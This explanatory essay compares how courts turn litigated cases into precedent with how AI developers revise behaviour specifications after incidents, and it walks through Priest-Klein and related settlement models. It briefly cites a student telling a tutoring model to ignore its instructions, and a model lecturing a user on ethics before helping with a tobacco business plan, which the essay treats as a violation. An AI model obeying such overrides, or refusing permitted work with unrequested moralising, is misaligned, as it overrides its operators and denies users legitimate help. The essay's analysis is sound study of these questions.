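# Common-law case selection and incident-driven revision of AI behavior rules

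## How courts and AI developers turn particular cases into general rules

Common law is law that judges make by deciding particular disputes. The reasons they give become rules that later courts apply to other people. Common law developed in England and spread to the United States, Canada, Australia and many other former British colonies. Much of the law of contracts and accidental injury in these countries began this way.

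AI developers also write general rules for how a model should behave, including when to refuse a request, whose instructions come first, and how to handle a question about medicine or politics. They draft the first version in advance, much as a legislature would, and later revise it partly in response to particular failures that came to light once people were using the model.

Neither courts nor AI developers see a random sample of the cases their rules will govern. People sue over grave injuries more often than over slight ones, and newspapers report a chatbot's dangerous answers but not the millions of dull ones. The cases that arrive are the case stream, and the systematic difference between them and the cases that never arrive is a selection effect. Concluding that this effect makes the rules worse requires further steps, each of which could fail.

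### From an injury to a precedent

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was hurt when one of its wooden wheels collapsed while he was in the car. At the time, a buyer could generally sue a careless manufacturer only if they had a contract with each other or the product was inherently dangerous. MacPherson's contract was with the dealer, but he sued Buick and won before a jury. Buick appealed, and in 1916 New York's highest court ruled for MacPherson. It held that a consumer could recover from a negligent manufacturer without a contract between them, even if the product was not inherently dangerous. Frederick Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) gives the ruling as a plain example of judges making law.

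Very few injuries reach a court. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, gave the early stages of a dispute their usual names. A person must first perceive an experience as an injury (naming), then hold someone else responsible (blaming), then ask that party for a remedy (claiming). Miller and Sarat, in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, surveyed households to estimate how often such steps occur.

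A more recent national survey asked American adults about significant injuries and illnesses that began in 2017. In 26 percent of cases, the person thought another party was at least partly responsible, and in 7 percent of all cases the person also sought compensation from that party. People contacted a lawyer in 4.1 percent of cases, hired one in 3.1 percent and filed a lawsuit in 2.4 percent. About three quarters of cases therefore dropped out because the person didn't blame anyone else, and nearly three quarters of the rest because the person didn't seek compensation. The later losses were smaller. About four in ten claimants never contacted a lawyer, and roughly a quarter of the remaining cases dropped out at each of the last two steps.

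Most of the first loss may be sensible, since the starting pool includes many illnesses that nobody caused. The second loss is harder to dismiss because these people did blame someone, and it depends on severity. Of those who called their condition extremely serious, 93 percent sought compensation, compared with between 26 and 40 percent at each lower level of severity.

Few lawsuits reach trial. Most American suits go to state courts, but the federal courts publish consistent yearly counts. In the year to September 2025, they closed 407,379 civil cases, of which 1,681, or 0.4 percent, reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-4*. One category of personal-injury suits, with 115 trials in 162,125 cases, lowers that share; without it, the share is about 0.6 percent. Both figures are far below the 4.3 percent that U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10* gives for 1990. Cases that did not reach trial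 ended in settlement, dismissal, a ruling without trial or some other way, and the counts do not separate these outcomes.

A dispute can still become a precedent (a past decision that later courts are expected to follow in similar cases) without a trial. A judge may dismiss a suit, or decide it on undisputed facts, and the loser may appeal that ruling. However, courts decided only 6,090 of the 10,766 federal appeals in private civil suits that ended in the same year, excluding prisoners' petitions, on the merits, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-1*. The other 43 percent ended on procedural grounds.

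Appeals courts then mark most of their decisions "unpublished", meaning they are not offered as binding precedent. U.S. Courts' *Table B-12* puts the unpublished share at 85.9 percent across all types of appeal, including criminal ones, which left 3,420 precedential opinions for the year. The Supreme Court decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals*. These figures describe different populations, so they can't be multiplied into a single survival rate, but many or most cases drop out at nearly every stage.

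A judgment binds only the parties to the case. Buick had to pay MacPherson, but no other carmaker owed him anything. Later courts apply the reasoning behind the judgment, so that similar cases are decided alike and people can plan around the law. Lower courts must follow the courts above them. A federal appeals court's precedential ruling binds every trial court in its region, as beSpacific's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* explains, so a company that never heard of the original suit will be subject to its rule if it is sued there over the same issue.

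This holds even when a court tries to say little. Schauer points out that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports, so once later courts must take the reason seriously, it works much like a rule. To check how seriously lawyers take past opinions, he looked at the 222 briefs filed in the Supreme Court in the last three months of 2004 and found that every one quoted an earlier decision of the Court.

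### From a conversation to a changed rule

AI developers write their rules for model behavior in several kinds of document. One is the model specification, which describes the intended behavior in some detail. The best known is OpenAI's Model Spec, first published as a draft in May 2024. It contains hard rules that users and outside developers cannot override, and a larger set of defaults that they can.

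Anthropic calls the principles it writes for its Claude models a "constitution". A constitution and a specification differ in emphasis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Claude's as more concerned with character and virtue.

A system prompt is text that the company running a product places before the user's conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives the example of a model instructed this way to act as a math tutor and give hints, never full solutions. If a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints. An edit to a system prompt takes effect in the next conversation, while a change to a specification or constitution mostly has to reach the model through training.

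In one of OpenAI's examples of a Model Spec violation, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model replies that the user must first address the ethics of the venture. If a released model did this, most users would rephrase the request or give up, and nobody at the company would hear of it. One user might send in a complaint. Another might post a screenshot, and if it spread far enough, the exchange would become a public incident, meaning behavior that draws wide outside attention through the press, social media, a lawsuit or an official inquiry.

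What is known about how OpenAI updates its Model Spec comes mainly from the company itself. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI lists four recurring inputs behind most updates. The first is public issues and feedback, meaning confusions, edge cases and failures in the Spec's wording or the models' behavior. The others are problems that staff find during development and testing, changes in the company's safety and behavior policies, and new capabilities or products, such as autonomous agents. OpenAI does not say how many updates each input accounts for, so the fact that public issues come first is weak evidence that they matter most.

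Staff then have to work out what kind of failure occurred. If training has taught a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and works "either to adjust behavior or the Model Spec". In the tobacco case, the written rule already gives the right answer, so the remedy is to retrain the model and leave the text unchanged. If the Spec had not covered the case, or if two careful readers could have drawn opposite answers from it, the same complaint would be a reason to write new text.

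Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change. A broad group from across the company approves the final version, and dozens of people have contributed wording. A new rule may come with an example, which gives a short prompt with a good answer and a bad one. The prompt is often a hard one, close to the line between good and bad answers. OpenAI keeps the number of examples small. Like precedents, they show how a principle applies to particular facts, and like precedents, they can teach little about difficult cases if their answers are obvious. Mowshowitz complains that this is true of many of the examples added in October 2026.

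Developers still have to train models to follow the written rules. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec zero to three months ahead of its current models, and it concedes that training never covers everything that comes up in real use. It has published scenarios for testing whether models follow each section of the Spec.

OpenAI has made many revisions without citing an incident. For the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, it drew partly on pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules, though it acknowledged in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. In October 2026 it reorganized the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgment in situations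 their instructions do not address. The same update dropped most of the style rules, and OpenAI asked members of the public where they disagreed with the new balance, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

### The two sequences side by side

OpenAI draws the legal comparison itself. A written constitution cannot anticipate every case, the company argues, so a working system also needs explicit rulings on the messy ones, and it wants the Model Spec to fill both roles. Stage by stage, the match looks like this:

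| Stage | Courts | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An injury or a broken agreement | A model gives a bad answer or takes a harmful action |
| Recognition | The victim blames another party | A user, journalist or employee sees a failure |
| Arrival | A claim, then a lawsuit | A complaint, publicity or a failed internal test |
| Loss along the way | No claim, settlement, dismissal, no appeal | No report, or a repair that leaves the rules alone |
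| Decision | Judges must rule for one party | Staff choose whether to act at all |
| General rule | A precedential opinion with reasons | New wording, a new example or an edited system prompt |
| Reach | Later disputes in the same jurisdiction | Later conversations with every model the rule covers |

The upper rows of the table match well. A developer doesn't learn of a failure that nobody recognizes as one, just as a judge doesn't learn of an injury that nobody is blamed for. The lower rows match less closely. The best-known theory of case selection, by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, is based on settlement, in which two opponents bargain, each with a guess about how a court would rule. A complaint about a chatbot usually involves no such bargain. Developers can also look for cases by testing their own models, while judges have to wait for somebody to sue. Courts publish yearly counts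 for several of their stages, but OpenAI's account includes none, so nobody outside can tell what share of reported failures leads to a changed rule.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Schauer argues that working from real cases can make for worse rules. The case at hand may be unlike most of the cases the rule will cover, and its presence may lead the judge to think it typical. The traditional view is that real cases make for better rules, because a judge can see in a live dispute how a rule affects actual people, while a drafter working in the abstract can only guess. Schauer extends his worry to families, private associations and administrative agencies, which often make a rule because of a single event. He thinks his simplest model, one case and one rule, describes them better than it describes the common law. The model also fits an AI developer that rewrites a rule after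 a week of bad press.

His argument has parts that can be true or false separately:

1. The case stream is unrepresentative. The cases that reach the rule-maker differ systematically from the cases the rule governs.
2. The rule-maker misreads the case or bends to it. Misreading means taking an unusual case for a typical one. Bending means knowing that it is unusual and still shaping the rule around it, perhaps out of sympathy or under pressure.
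3. The resulting rule is worse over all the cases it governs.

The second has to be established separately before arguing from the first to the third, though people often assume it. An invented example shows why. Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions about doses of a medicine, 990 from ordinary users and 10 from people in danger of harming themselves. The developer receives ten complaints, nine of which concern people in danger. People in danger therefore account for 90 percent of the complaints but only 1 percent of the questions. The developer can leave the rule alone, have the model add a warning, or have it refuse such questions. The harms below are in arbitrary units.

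| Rule | Cost per ordinary question | Cost per dangerous question | Total for the real 1,000 | Total if the complaints were typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as before | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| Answer with a warning | 0.1 | 20 | 299 | 18,010 |
| Refuse | 2 | 0 | 1,980 | 200 |

A developer who knows that complaints are skewed, and checks them against real traffic, picks the warning, which is the best of the three rules for everyone. The first claim is true here and the third is false. Without those unrepresentative complaints, the developer might never have learned of the problem.

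A developer who assumes the complaints are typical chooses refusal, which nearly doubles total harm compared with the original rule. A developer who has the right numbers may also choose refusal to avoid more bad press. Both decisions cause the same harm, but better data would correct only the first developer's mistake.

A developer can misjudge its traffic and still choose the right rule. A skewed stream of cases does damage only when the best rule for the skewed mix differs from the best rule for the true mix. If a refusal caused an ordinary user 0.2 units of harm instead of 2, for example, refusing would cause 198 units in total and would be the best rule under either mix.

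The third claim also needs a measure of distortion, which is the gap between the rule adopted because of a particular case and the best rule for all the cases it governs. In the table, this is the distance from 299. A rule at 600 would be distorted by this measure but still much better than the developer's starting point of 1,000.

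## Models of which disputes reach a court's judgment

A lawsuit that settles produces no verdict, opinion or precedent. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that cases do not settle at random, so those that remain are not a fair sample of the cases filed. They built a model of which cases settle. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, report that by one count the article is the 47th most cited in legal scholarship.

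Many people remember the article only for its bolder claim, that plaintiffs will tend to win half of all trials. That claim has held up badly. The same model also implies that settlement is selective, and this claim has held up well.

### Disputes as points on a line

*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) illustrates the model with a driver who hits someone where the speed limit is 30 miles per hour. The law makes her liable if she was speeding, but nobody knows her exact speed. She remembers her last glance at the speedometer, the victim remembers how fast the car seemed to be coming, and both sides can consult witnesses and physical evidence. Each side's estimate is usually within about 5 miles per hour of the truth.

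Priest and Klein place every dispute on a line like this one. The symbols are as follows, with invented dollar amounts for the accident.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| y | The true facts of the dispute | The car's actual speed |
| y∗ | The decision standard, where the outcome switches from one party to the other | 30 mph |
| y_p, y_d | The plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of y | Each side's guess at the speed |
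| σ | The standard deviation of each side's error | 5 mph |
| P_p, P_d | The plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win | Worked out below |
| J | The damages the defendant pays after losing | $90,000 |
| C | Both sides' trial costs, C_p + C_d | $20,000 each, so $40,000 |
| S | Both sides' costs of settling, S_p + S_d | $5,000 each, so $10,000 |

The plaintiff wins every case to the right of y∗ and loses every case to the left. Courts make no mistakes in this model, so the plaintiff's true chance of winning is always either 0 or 100 percent. The only uncertainty comes from the parties, who each estimate the true value y with some error. The plaintiff's estimate is y_p = y + ε_p and the defendant's is y_d = y + ε_d, where the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero.

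Each side knows that its estimate could be wrong and turns it into a probability:

P_p = Φ((y_p − y∗)/σ) and P_d = Φ((y_d − y∗)/σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A plaintiff who thinks the car was going exactly 30, the speed limit, gives herself a 50 percent chance of winning. If she thinks it was going 35, one standard deviation over the limit, she gives herself an 84 percent chance.

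Most other models start from the probability that the plaintiff will win instead of the line of facts. Klerman and Lee suggest that Priest and Klein used the line because it has no ends, so errors can't produce impossible estimates. With probabilities, if a plaintiff's true chance is 98 percent and people's errors run to 5 points in either direction, some people will estimate it at 103 percent.

The parties then bargain. Going to trial is worth P_p × J − C_p to the plaintiff, and settling costs her S_p, so the least she will accept is P_p × J − C_p + S_p. By the same reasoning, the most the defendant will pay is P_d × J + C_d − S_d. If her minimum is higher than his maximum, no settlement can satisfy both, and they go to trial. Rearranged, the condition for a trial is:

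P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J

Economists call this the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, after three scholars who developed it in the early 1970s. The left side is the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning minus the defendant's estimate of that chance. The right side is what the parties would save by settling, as a share of the damages. In the example, the saving is $30,000 out of $90,000, or one third, so the case goes to trial only if her estimate is more than 33 percentage points above the defendant's. If each side is pessimistic about its own chances, they always settle.

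The condition leaves out much of real bargaining. Priest and Klein assume that parties settle whenever some amount would suit both of them, but people often hold out for more and end up with no settlement. They also assume that the two sides don't share their estimates. If they did, each might revise its estimate toward the other's until they agreed, and every case would settle. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, defend both simplifications, partly because it isn't obvious how to get two opponents to reveal honestly what they think.

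### Why close cases go to trial

Suppose the plaintiff thinks the car was going 30 and the defendant thinks it was going 25, a difference of one standard deviation. The plaintiff puts her chances of winning at 50 percent and the defendant puts them at 16 percent, a gap of 34 percentage points.

Now suppose the plaintiff thinks the car was going 20 and the defendant thinks 15. They disagree about the speed by the same amount as before, but the plaintiff now puts her chances at 2.2 percent and the defendant puts them at 0.1 percent, a gap of about 2 points. Klerman and Lee work through both cases in standard deviations, which are converted to speeds here.

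Priest and Klein set the threshold at one third when they simulated their model. The 34-point gap is just above it. The plaintiff will accept no less than $30,000 and the defendant will pay at most about $29,300. They are roughly $700 apart, so they go to trial. With the 2-point gap, which is far below the threshold, the plaintiff expects to win only about $2,000 at a trial that would cost her $20,000, and a real plaintiff might give up. Priest and Klein assume that she can always credibly threaten to go to trial, but Klerman, Lee and Liu later dropped that assumption.

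The difference comes from the shape of the bell curve. Most of its area lies near the middle, so changing an estimate by 5 miles per hour near the speed limit moves a lot of probability from one side of the limit to the other. Far from the limit, the same change moves little probability because only the thin tail of the curve crosses the limit. If the car was really going 50, an error of 5 in either direction still leaves both sides sure that the driver was speeding, so they disagree about little except how much the driver should pay.

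With the threshold at one third, the model implies these chances of a trial:

| Actual speed | Distance from the standard | Chance of trial |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 0 | 22% |
| 25 or 35 mph | 1σ | 15% |
| 20 or 40 mph | 2σ | 4% |
| 15 or 45 mph | 3σ | 0.5% |

When the car was going exactly 30, each side's estimate of the plaintiff's chances is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. The probability that the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than a third of that range is (2/3)²/2, or 2/9, which gives the figure in the top row. Even the closest possible case therefore settles more than three-quarters of the time. Close cases dominate trials in this model because other cases almost always settle.

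The one-third threshold is poorly supported. Priest and Klein took it from the contingent fee, the share of the winnings that an American plaintiff's lawyer usually keeps. Klerman and Lee point out that under a simple contingent fee the plaintiff pays the same third whether she settles or goes to trial, so the fee adds nothing to C − S, the difference between the costs of trial and settlement. The one-third figure also leaves out what the defendant spends. Correcting the first problem would lower the threshold, while correcting the second would raise it. Klerman and Lee believe that the mistake led Priest and Klein to underestimate how badly parties predict trials. That would fit a true threshold above one third, because a higher threshold lets parties make larger errors and still settle as often as they do.

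A different threshold changes every number in the table, but as long as trials cost more than settlements, the chance of a trial is still highest at the standard and falls equally on either side of it.

### Why plaintiffs win half only in the limit

If the underlying accidents were spread evenly around 30 miles per hour, the symmetry would mean that half of all trials involve drivers over the limit and half involve drivers under it. The accidents may not be spread evenly, though.

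Suppose that accidents at 25 miles per hour are three times as common as accidents at 35, and that the number falls by a constant proportion with each extra mile per hour in between. Accidents at either speed have a 15 percent chance of going to trial, so plaintiffs win only a quarter of the resulting trials. If better evidence cuts the parties' typical error from 5 miles per hour to 1, the accidents one standard deviation from the limit are at 29 and 31. These still have a 15 percent chance of going to trial, but they are almost equally common, so plaintiffs win about 45 percent of the trials. If the typical error falls to a tenth of a mile per hour, they win about 49.5 percent.

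In general, let z be a dispute's distance from the standard in units of σ, let Π(z) be the chance of trial at that distance, and let g be the density of disputes along the line. The plaintiff's win rate at trial is:

∫₀^∞ Π(z) g(σz + y∗) dz ÷ ∫₋∞^∞ Π(z) g(σz + y∗) dz

The numerator counts the trials that plaintiffs win, and the denominator counts all trials. As σ approaches zero, g(σz + y∗) approaches g(y∗), a constant that cancels. This leaves the area under the right half of Π divided by the area under all of Π, which is one half because Π is symmetric. The limit therefore doesn't depend on the shape of the original distribution or the location of the standard.

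But as σ shrinks, trials disappear too. Parties who can predict the outcome perfectly never go to trial, so the win rate reaches exactly 50 percent only in the limit where there are no trials left to observe. The result is useful only if real parties predict well enough for the limit to be a good approximation.

Priest and Klein thought that actual litigation was close to the limiting case, in which their model predicts that plaintiffs win 50 percent of trials. About 1 percent of American cases reached trial, so they inferred that the other 99 percent settled. That inference counts dismissals and other rulings without trial as settlements. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds, and in other countries it is often 20 percent or lower. Parties who settle that seldom must disagree a lot, so actual litigation is probably far from the limit. Siegelman and Waldfogel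 (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, had already complained that most tests of the model concentrated on the 50 percent figure, which holds only at the limit.

### Five hypotheses that need separate verdicts

Priest and Klein supported their results with graphs and simulations but did not prove them. No one proved them for 32 years, partly because the win rate is a ratio of triple integrals with no simple formula. Lee and Klerman supplied the proofs in 2016, which required separating several claims that readers had treated as one.

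| Hypothesis | Claim | Verdict under Priest and Klein's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that go to trial are not a random or representative sample of all disputes | Proved |
| Fifty-percent limit | With equal stakes, the plaintiff's win rate at trial approaches 50 percent as the parties' errors approach zero | Proved |
| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50 percent than it would be if every dispute went to trial | Proved for small enough errors; otherwise only sometimes true |
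| Asymmetric stakes | In the same limit, the side with more at stake wins more than half of trials | Proved |
| No inferences | Win rates at trial reveal nothing about the law or the people applying it | Generally false |

The proofs are more general than the original article. They hold for any distribution of disputes that is continuous, bounded and positive everywhere. They also hold whether the parties ignore how common each kind of dispute is, as Priest and Klein assumed, or take it into account.

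The bias hypothesis can fail. Suppose that plaintiffs would win 49 percent of all disputes, but that most disputes near the standard fall just on the side where plaintiffs lose. Most trials come from those disputes, so plaintiffs might win only 30 percent of trials, which is further from 50 percent than 49 is. Lee and Klerman found that the hypothesis holds at every level of error for distributions that are both symmetric and log-concave (roughly bell-shaped), but that neither property is enough by itself.

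Stakes are unequal when a verdict has consequences for one side beyond the damages. A manufacturer that loses a product-liability suit may lose its reputation, and other customers may use the judgment against it. The same could be true of a company sued over its chatbot. In patent suits, the plaintiff often has more to lose, because a ruling that the patent is invalid would end its claims against everyone else.

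Suppose the defendant stands to lose J and the plaintiff stands to gain α × J. The condition for a trial becomes α × P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J. If α is one half and the threshold is one third, even a plaintiff who is certain of victory will go to trial only if the defendant puts her chance of winning below one in six. A defendant with a lot to lose will pay to avoid any trial it might lose, so most of the remaining trials are ones it expects to win, usually with good reason. If α is instead greater than one plus the threshold, even cases the plaintiff is sure to win go to trial, because she has so much more at stake that the defendant will never offer enough to settle.

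This may be the most important of the five for the growth of precedent. A defendant that expects many similar suits cares about the rule a court might announce as well as the damages, so it has a reason to settle cases likely to set an unfavorable precedent and fight those likely to set a favorable one.

Under the no-inferences hypothesis, outsiders cannot infer the legal standard from how often plaintiffs win at trial. Suppose a city raises its speed limit from 30 to 40. The parties know about the change, so accidents at 30, which are no longer close calls, start to settle, and accidents at 40 go to trial instead. In the limit, plaintiffs still win half of trials, even though fewer drivers now break the law.

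Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, showed that this re-sorting is only partial away from the limit. Under plausible conditions it reduces the change in the win rate without eliminating it, so verdicts can still provide some information about the law. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, considers this too optimistic. He accepts that a pro-plaintiff change in the law raises the win rate under some conditions, but he argues that nobody can easily tell whether those conditions hold in a given set of cases, so assuming them is little better than assuming there is no selection. He has a point, since a particular change in win rates may reveal little even though win rates are sometimes informative.

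### When one side knows more

Priest and Klein's model assumes that both sides are equally uninformed, but often one side knows more. A surgeon may know whether she made a mistake, while her patient knows only that the operation went badly. While Priest and Klein were developing their model, other economists were building models in which one side knows the plaintiff's chances of winning and the other knows only the average. Economists call such a model a screening model if the uninformed side makes the settlement offer, because the offer sorts strong cases from weak ones.

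Suppose a patient sues a surgeon for $100,000, a trial would cost each side $10,000, and settling is free. Half of the surgeons in this position have a weak defense and would lose at trial 80 percent of the time, while the other half have a strong defense and would lose 20 percent. The surgeon knows how strong her defense is, but the patient doesn't. He can make one settlement demand, which she must accept or reject.

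The patient could ask for $30,000 and be certain to get it. A surgeon with a strong defense expects a trial to cost her $20,000 in damages and $10,000 in fees, so she would be just willing to accept, and a surgeon with a weak defense would accept gladly.

Or he could ask for $90,000. A surgeon with a weak defense expects to lose $80,000 plus her fees at trial, so she would barely be willing to accept this too. A surgeon with a strong defense refuses and goes to court, where the patient expects $20,000 less his own $10,000 in costs. Half the time he gets $90,000 and half the time he averages $10,000, so he expects $50,000 overall.

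The patient is better off asking for $90,000. Only surgeons with strong defenses then go to trial, and patients win 20 percent of those trials. If every case had gone to trial, patients would have won 50 percent. They would have won 80 percent of the cases that settled. Selection here is at least as strong as in Priest and Klein's model, but it favors cases that the better-informed side will probably win, rather than close cases.

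This example uses the two-type version of the model that *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (Shavell 1996) made famous. The title states the result. If the two kinds of surgeon would instead lose 90 and 60 percent of the time, the patient's best demand is $100,000, which brings him $75,000 on average, compared with $70,000 from a demand that everyone would accept. Only the surgeons who would lose 60 percent of the time refuse, so patients win 60 percent of trials, even though the surgeons still know more than the patients.

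Gelbach's general condition is that the aggressive demand pays when the difference between the two probabilities exceeds the ratio of total trial costs to damages multiplied by the ratio of strong defenses to weak ones. Some combination of costs and proportions satisfies this for nearly any win rate, and the remaining win rates are possible if the other side is the informed one. Shavell adds that the settled cases could have had any other win rate had they gone to trial, and he concludes that 50 percent has no special status in theory or in the data.

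Other economists got firmer predictions by assuming more. Hylton (1993), in *Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, predicted that plaintiffs would win less than half of trials where defendants know more, and more than half where plaintiffs do. Hylton (2000), in *An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation*, also modeled the earlier decision to take care. In that model, each defendant knows whether she met the legal standard, and courts sometimes get it wrong. Careless defendants settle more often than careful ones, so careful defendants are overrepresented at trial and plaintiffs usually win less than half the time, except when stakes are low and most people break the rule. If everybody obeys the rule, or nobody does, there are no trials, because the plaintiff then knows whether the defendant complied.

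Verdicts can therefore make courts look less accurate than they are. Suppose a court decides wrongly 10 percent of the time, whether the defendant was careful or careless. If half of the defendants at trial were careless, 10 percent of its findings of liability are mistaken. If settlement has removed most of the careless defendants, so that 90 percent of those left were careful, half of its findings of liability are mistaken, even though the court still decides only 10 percent of cases wrongly.

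In a signaling model, the informed side makes the offer instead, and the offer may reveal what that side knows. A surgeon with a weak defense is tempted to offer very little, as a surgeon with a strong defense would. To deter this, the patient has to refuse low offers some of the time and go to trial. Gelbach restates a version in which the chance of trial is 1 − exp(−(1 − q)/K), where q is the plaintiff's true chance of winning and K is total trial costs divided by the damages. With K at 0.2, as in the surgeon example, a case goes to trial 39 percent of the time if the plaintiff has a 90 percent chance of winning, and 99 percent of the time if he has a 10 percent chance. Nobody should take the 99 percent literally, but as under screening, a trial is more likely when the informed side has a better case.

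Assuming that one side knows everything and the other nothing is also unrealistic. Klerman, Lee and Liu give the example of a fired employee who sues for discrimination. She knows more about how her supervisor treated her, and her employer knows more about how her work compared with her colleagues', but each knows something about both. They therefore returned to Priest and Klein's line of facts, where both sides have overlapping but imperfect information, and added explicit bargaining, which the original lacked. In most versions of their model, close cases again went to trial and extreme ones settled.

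The 50 percent win rate depended more on the model's assumptions. When one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can settle nearly all the cases it would probably lose. If the plaintiff makes the offer, the remaining trials are those she is likely but not very likely to win, and she wins more than half. An observer who saw plaintiffs winning most trials might conclude that the law strongly favored them, even though the cases were close and favored them only slightly.

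### What survives in nearly every model

Gelbach showed that any of these models can be written as a Priest-Klein model, including the one-third-style threshold for trial, provided that costs and stakes may vary from case to case. The models therefore differ in what they assume about how facts, errors, costs and stakes are distributed among disputes. Gelbach also extended Shavell's result to models in which both sides are equally and very well informed, by assuming that when they disagree, one side tends to be nearer the truth.

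So theory alone cannot predict the win rate or settle whether trials overrepresent close cases or one-sided ones, and court records are needed to find out which pattern holds in practice. The models do generally predict that tried cases will be an unrepresentative sample of disputes. Klerman and Lee know of only one exception, which they helped to build. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) presents that model. In their New York data, the average settlement was very close to the average judgment. Every existing model predicted a biased sample, so they wrote one that didn't. They also showed that generalized versions of the older models could fit the same data.

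The direction matters for the rules judges make, because it determines what a judge would get wrong by treating the cases in court as typical. If Priest and Klein are right, those cases are close to the legal line, and a judge who generalized from them would think that most drivers who hit people were going about 30. If defendants know more and screening is the better model, she would think that most people who get sued did little wrong. She might then relax a rule that was working well, because the defendants who had plainly broken it had settled before reaching her court.

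## Models of how hard cases bend a rule and whether later cases correct it

Even a judge who knows a case is unusual may bend the law to spare one of the parties. The saying "hard cases make bad law" describes this, and English judges in the 1830s were already repeating it as something they had heard from others.

### The maxim and the rule it protected

In Hodgens v. Hodgens (1837), a man whose wealthy wife had left him asked for money from her property to support their children. The law did not require a mother to support her children while their father was alive. A Dublin court granted his request anyway so that the children would not be destitute, but the House of Lords reversed the order. Lord Wynford agreed that the case was "extremely hard" but said that upholding the order would make bad law. He hoped the wife would still feel bound by the law of God to support her children.

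Five years later, in Winterbottom v. Wright, a coach driver hurt in an accident sued the man who had supplied the coach, alleging hidden defects. The driver lost because the supplier owed a duty only to the party that had contracted for the coach. Baron Rolfe, one of the judges, admitted the hardship but refused to let it influence him, writing that hard cases "are apt to introduce bad law".

But the rule he was protecting did not last. Buick relied on it unsuccessfully against Donald MacPherson, and the House of Lords abandoned it too, in Donoghue v. Stevenson in 1932. *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani 2021), which traces this history and builds a formal model of the maxim, suggests that victims like the coach driver eventually taught judges what was wrong with the rule. In one of the maxim's founding cases, therefore, the judge used it to defend a bad law against a sensible exception.

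The most cited version of the saying about hard cases comes from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1904 dissent in the Northern Securities case. Theodore Roosevelt's administration had challenged the merger of competing railroads into Northern Securities, and the Supreme Court struck the merger down. "Great cases, like hard cases, make bad law," Holmes wrote. By great cases he meant those that arouse overwhelming interest at the time, whatever their importance for future law. He said such interest exerts "a kind of hydraulic pressure" on settled principles. Holmes's version fits an AI developer after a public incident better than the older saying does, because the pressure comes from public attention as well as from pity.

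Shahshahani separates three things that "hard" can mean:

- **Special hardship**: the case has a striking fact that the legal rule has no place for, such as the poverty of the Hodgens children.
- **Importance**: a great deal hangs on who wins this dispute, as in Northern Securities.
- **Closeness**: the facts lie near the legal line, so a small change in them would change the outcome.

Lawyers use "hard case" in the third sense all the time, but Shahshahani knows of nobody who has used the maxim that way. Hardship and closeness are easy to confuse, but they have different effects. The coach driver suffered terrible hardship, but his case was not close at all under the law of 1842.

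### An actress with no copyright claim

Cindy Lee Garcia answered a casting call for an action film set in the Arabian desert. The filmmakers later dubbed over her few lines with insults to the prophet Muhammad, and a trailer for the film, *Innocence of Muslims*, went up on YouTube. The trailer set off protests around the world, and Garcia received death threats. She sued to have it taken down, claiming she owned the copyright in her performance.

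She would ordinarily have had no chance, because when many people make a film together, copyright law treats only those with artistic control, such as the producer or the director, as its authors. A looser test would require filmmakers to negotiate rights with much of the cast and crew. In 2014 a panel of the federal appeals court that covers California still ruled for her, but the next year a larger group of the court's judges reheard the case and reversed the panel. Shahshahani reads the first ruling as a plain instance of the maxim, and thinks the court could resist bending the rule the second time because the hardship fell on only one person.

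### How one case moves a cutoff

In Shahshahani's model, every case has two relevant facts, x₁ and x₂, each measured from 0 to 1. For Garcia, x₁ could stand for the weakness of her claim to authorship and x₂ for the harm she would suffer if she lost. Ideally, a claimant wins whenever x₂ is greater than x₁. But the court can't write x₂ into its rule, either because a legislature has ruled it out, because x₂ would be too hard to prove, or because including it would make the law too complicated to follow. The court can only choose a cutoff r for x₁, below which claimants win and above which they lose.

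Every possible cutoff leads to some wrong decisions. If cases are spread evenly over all combinations of the two facts, the claimant wrongly wins in r²/2 of them and wrongly loses in (1 − r)²/2. The court knows that the best available rule is r = 1/2, which minimizes the total but still gets a quarter of cases wrong.

The court also cares about the person standing in front of it. Its payoff is:

U = −|r − 1/2| + e × (1 if the present case comes out right, 0 if it doesn't)

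The weight e is how much it matters to decide this particular case correctly. The court will move its cutoff to reach the right result if the distance required is less than e, and it moves only as far as necessary. When e is 0.2, the results for three invented claimants are as follows.

| x₁ | x₂ | Who should win | Result at a cutoff of 0.5 | Move needed | What the court does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
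| 0.4 | 0.9 | Claimant | Claimant wins | None | Keeps 0.5 |
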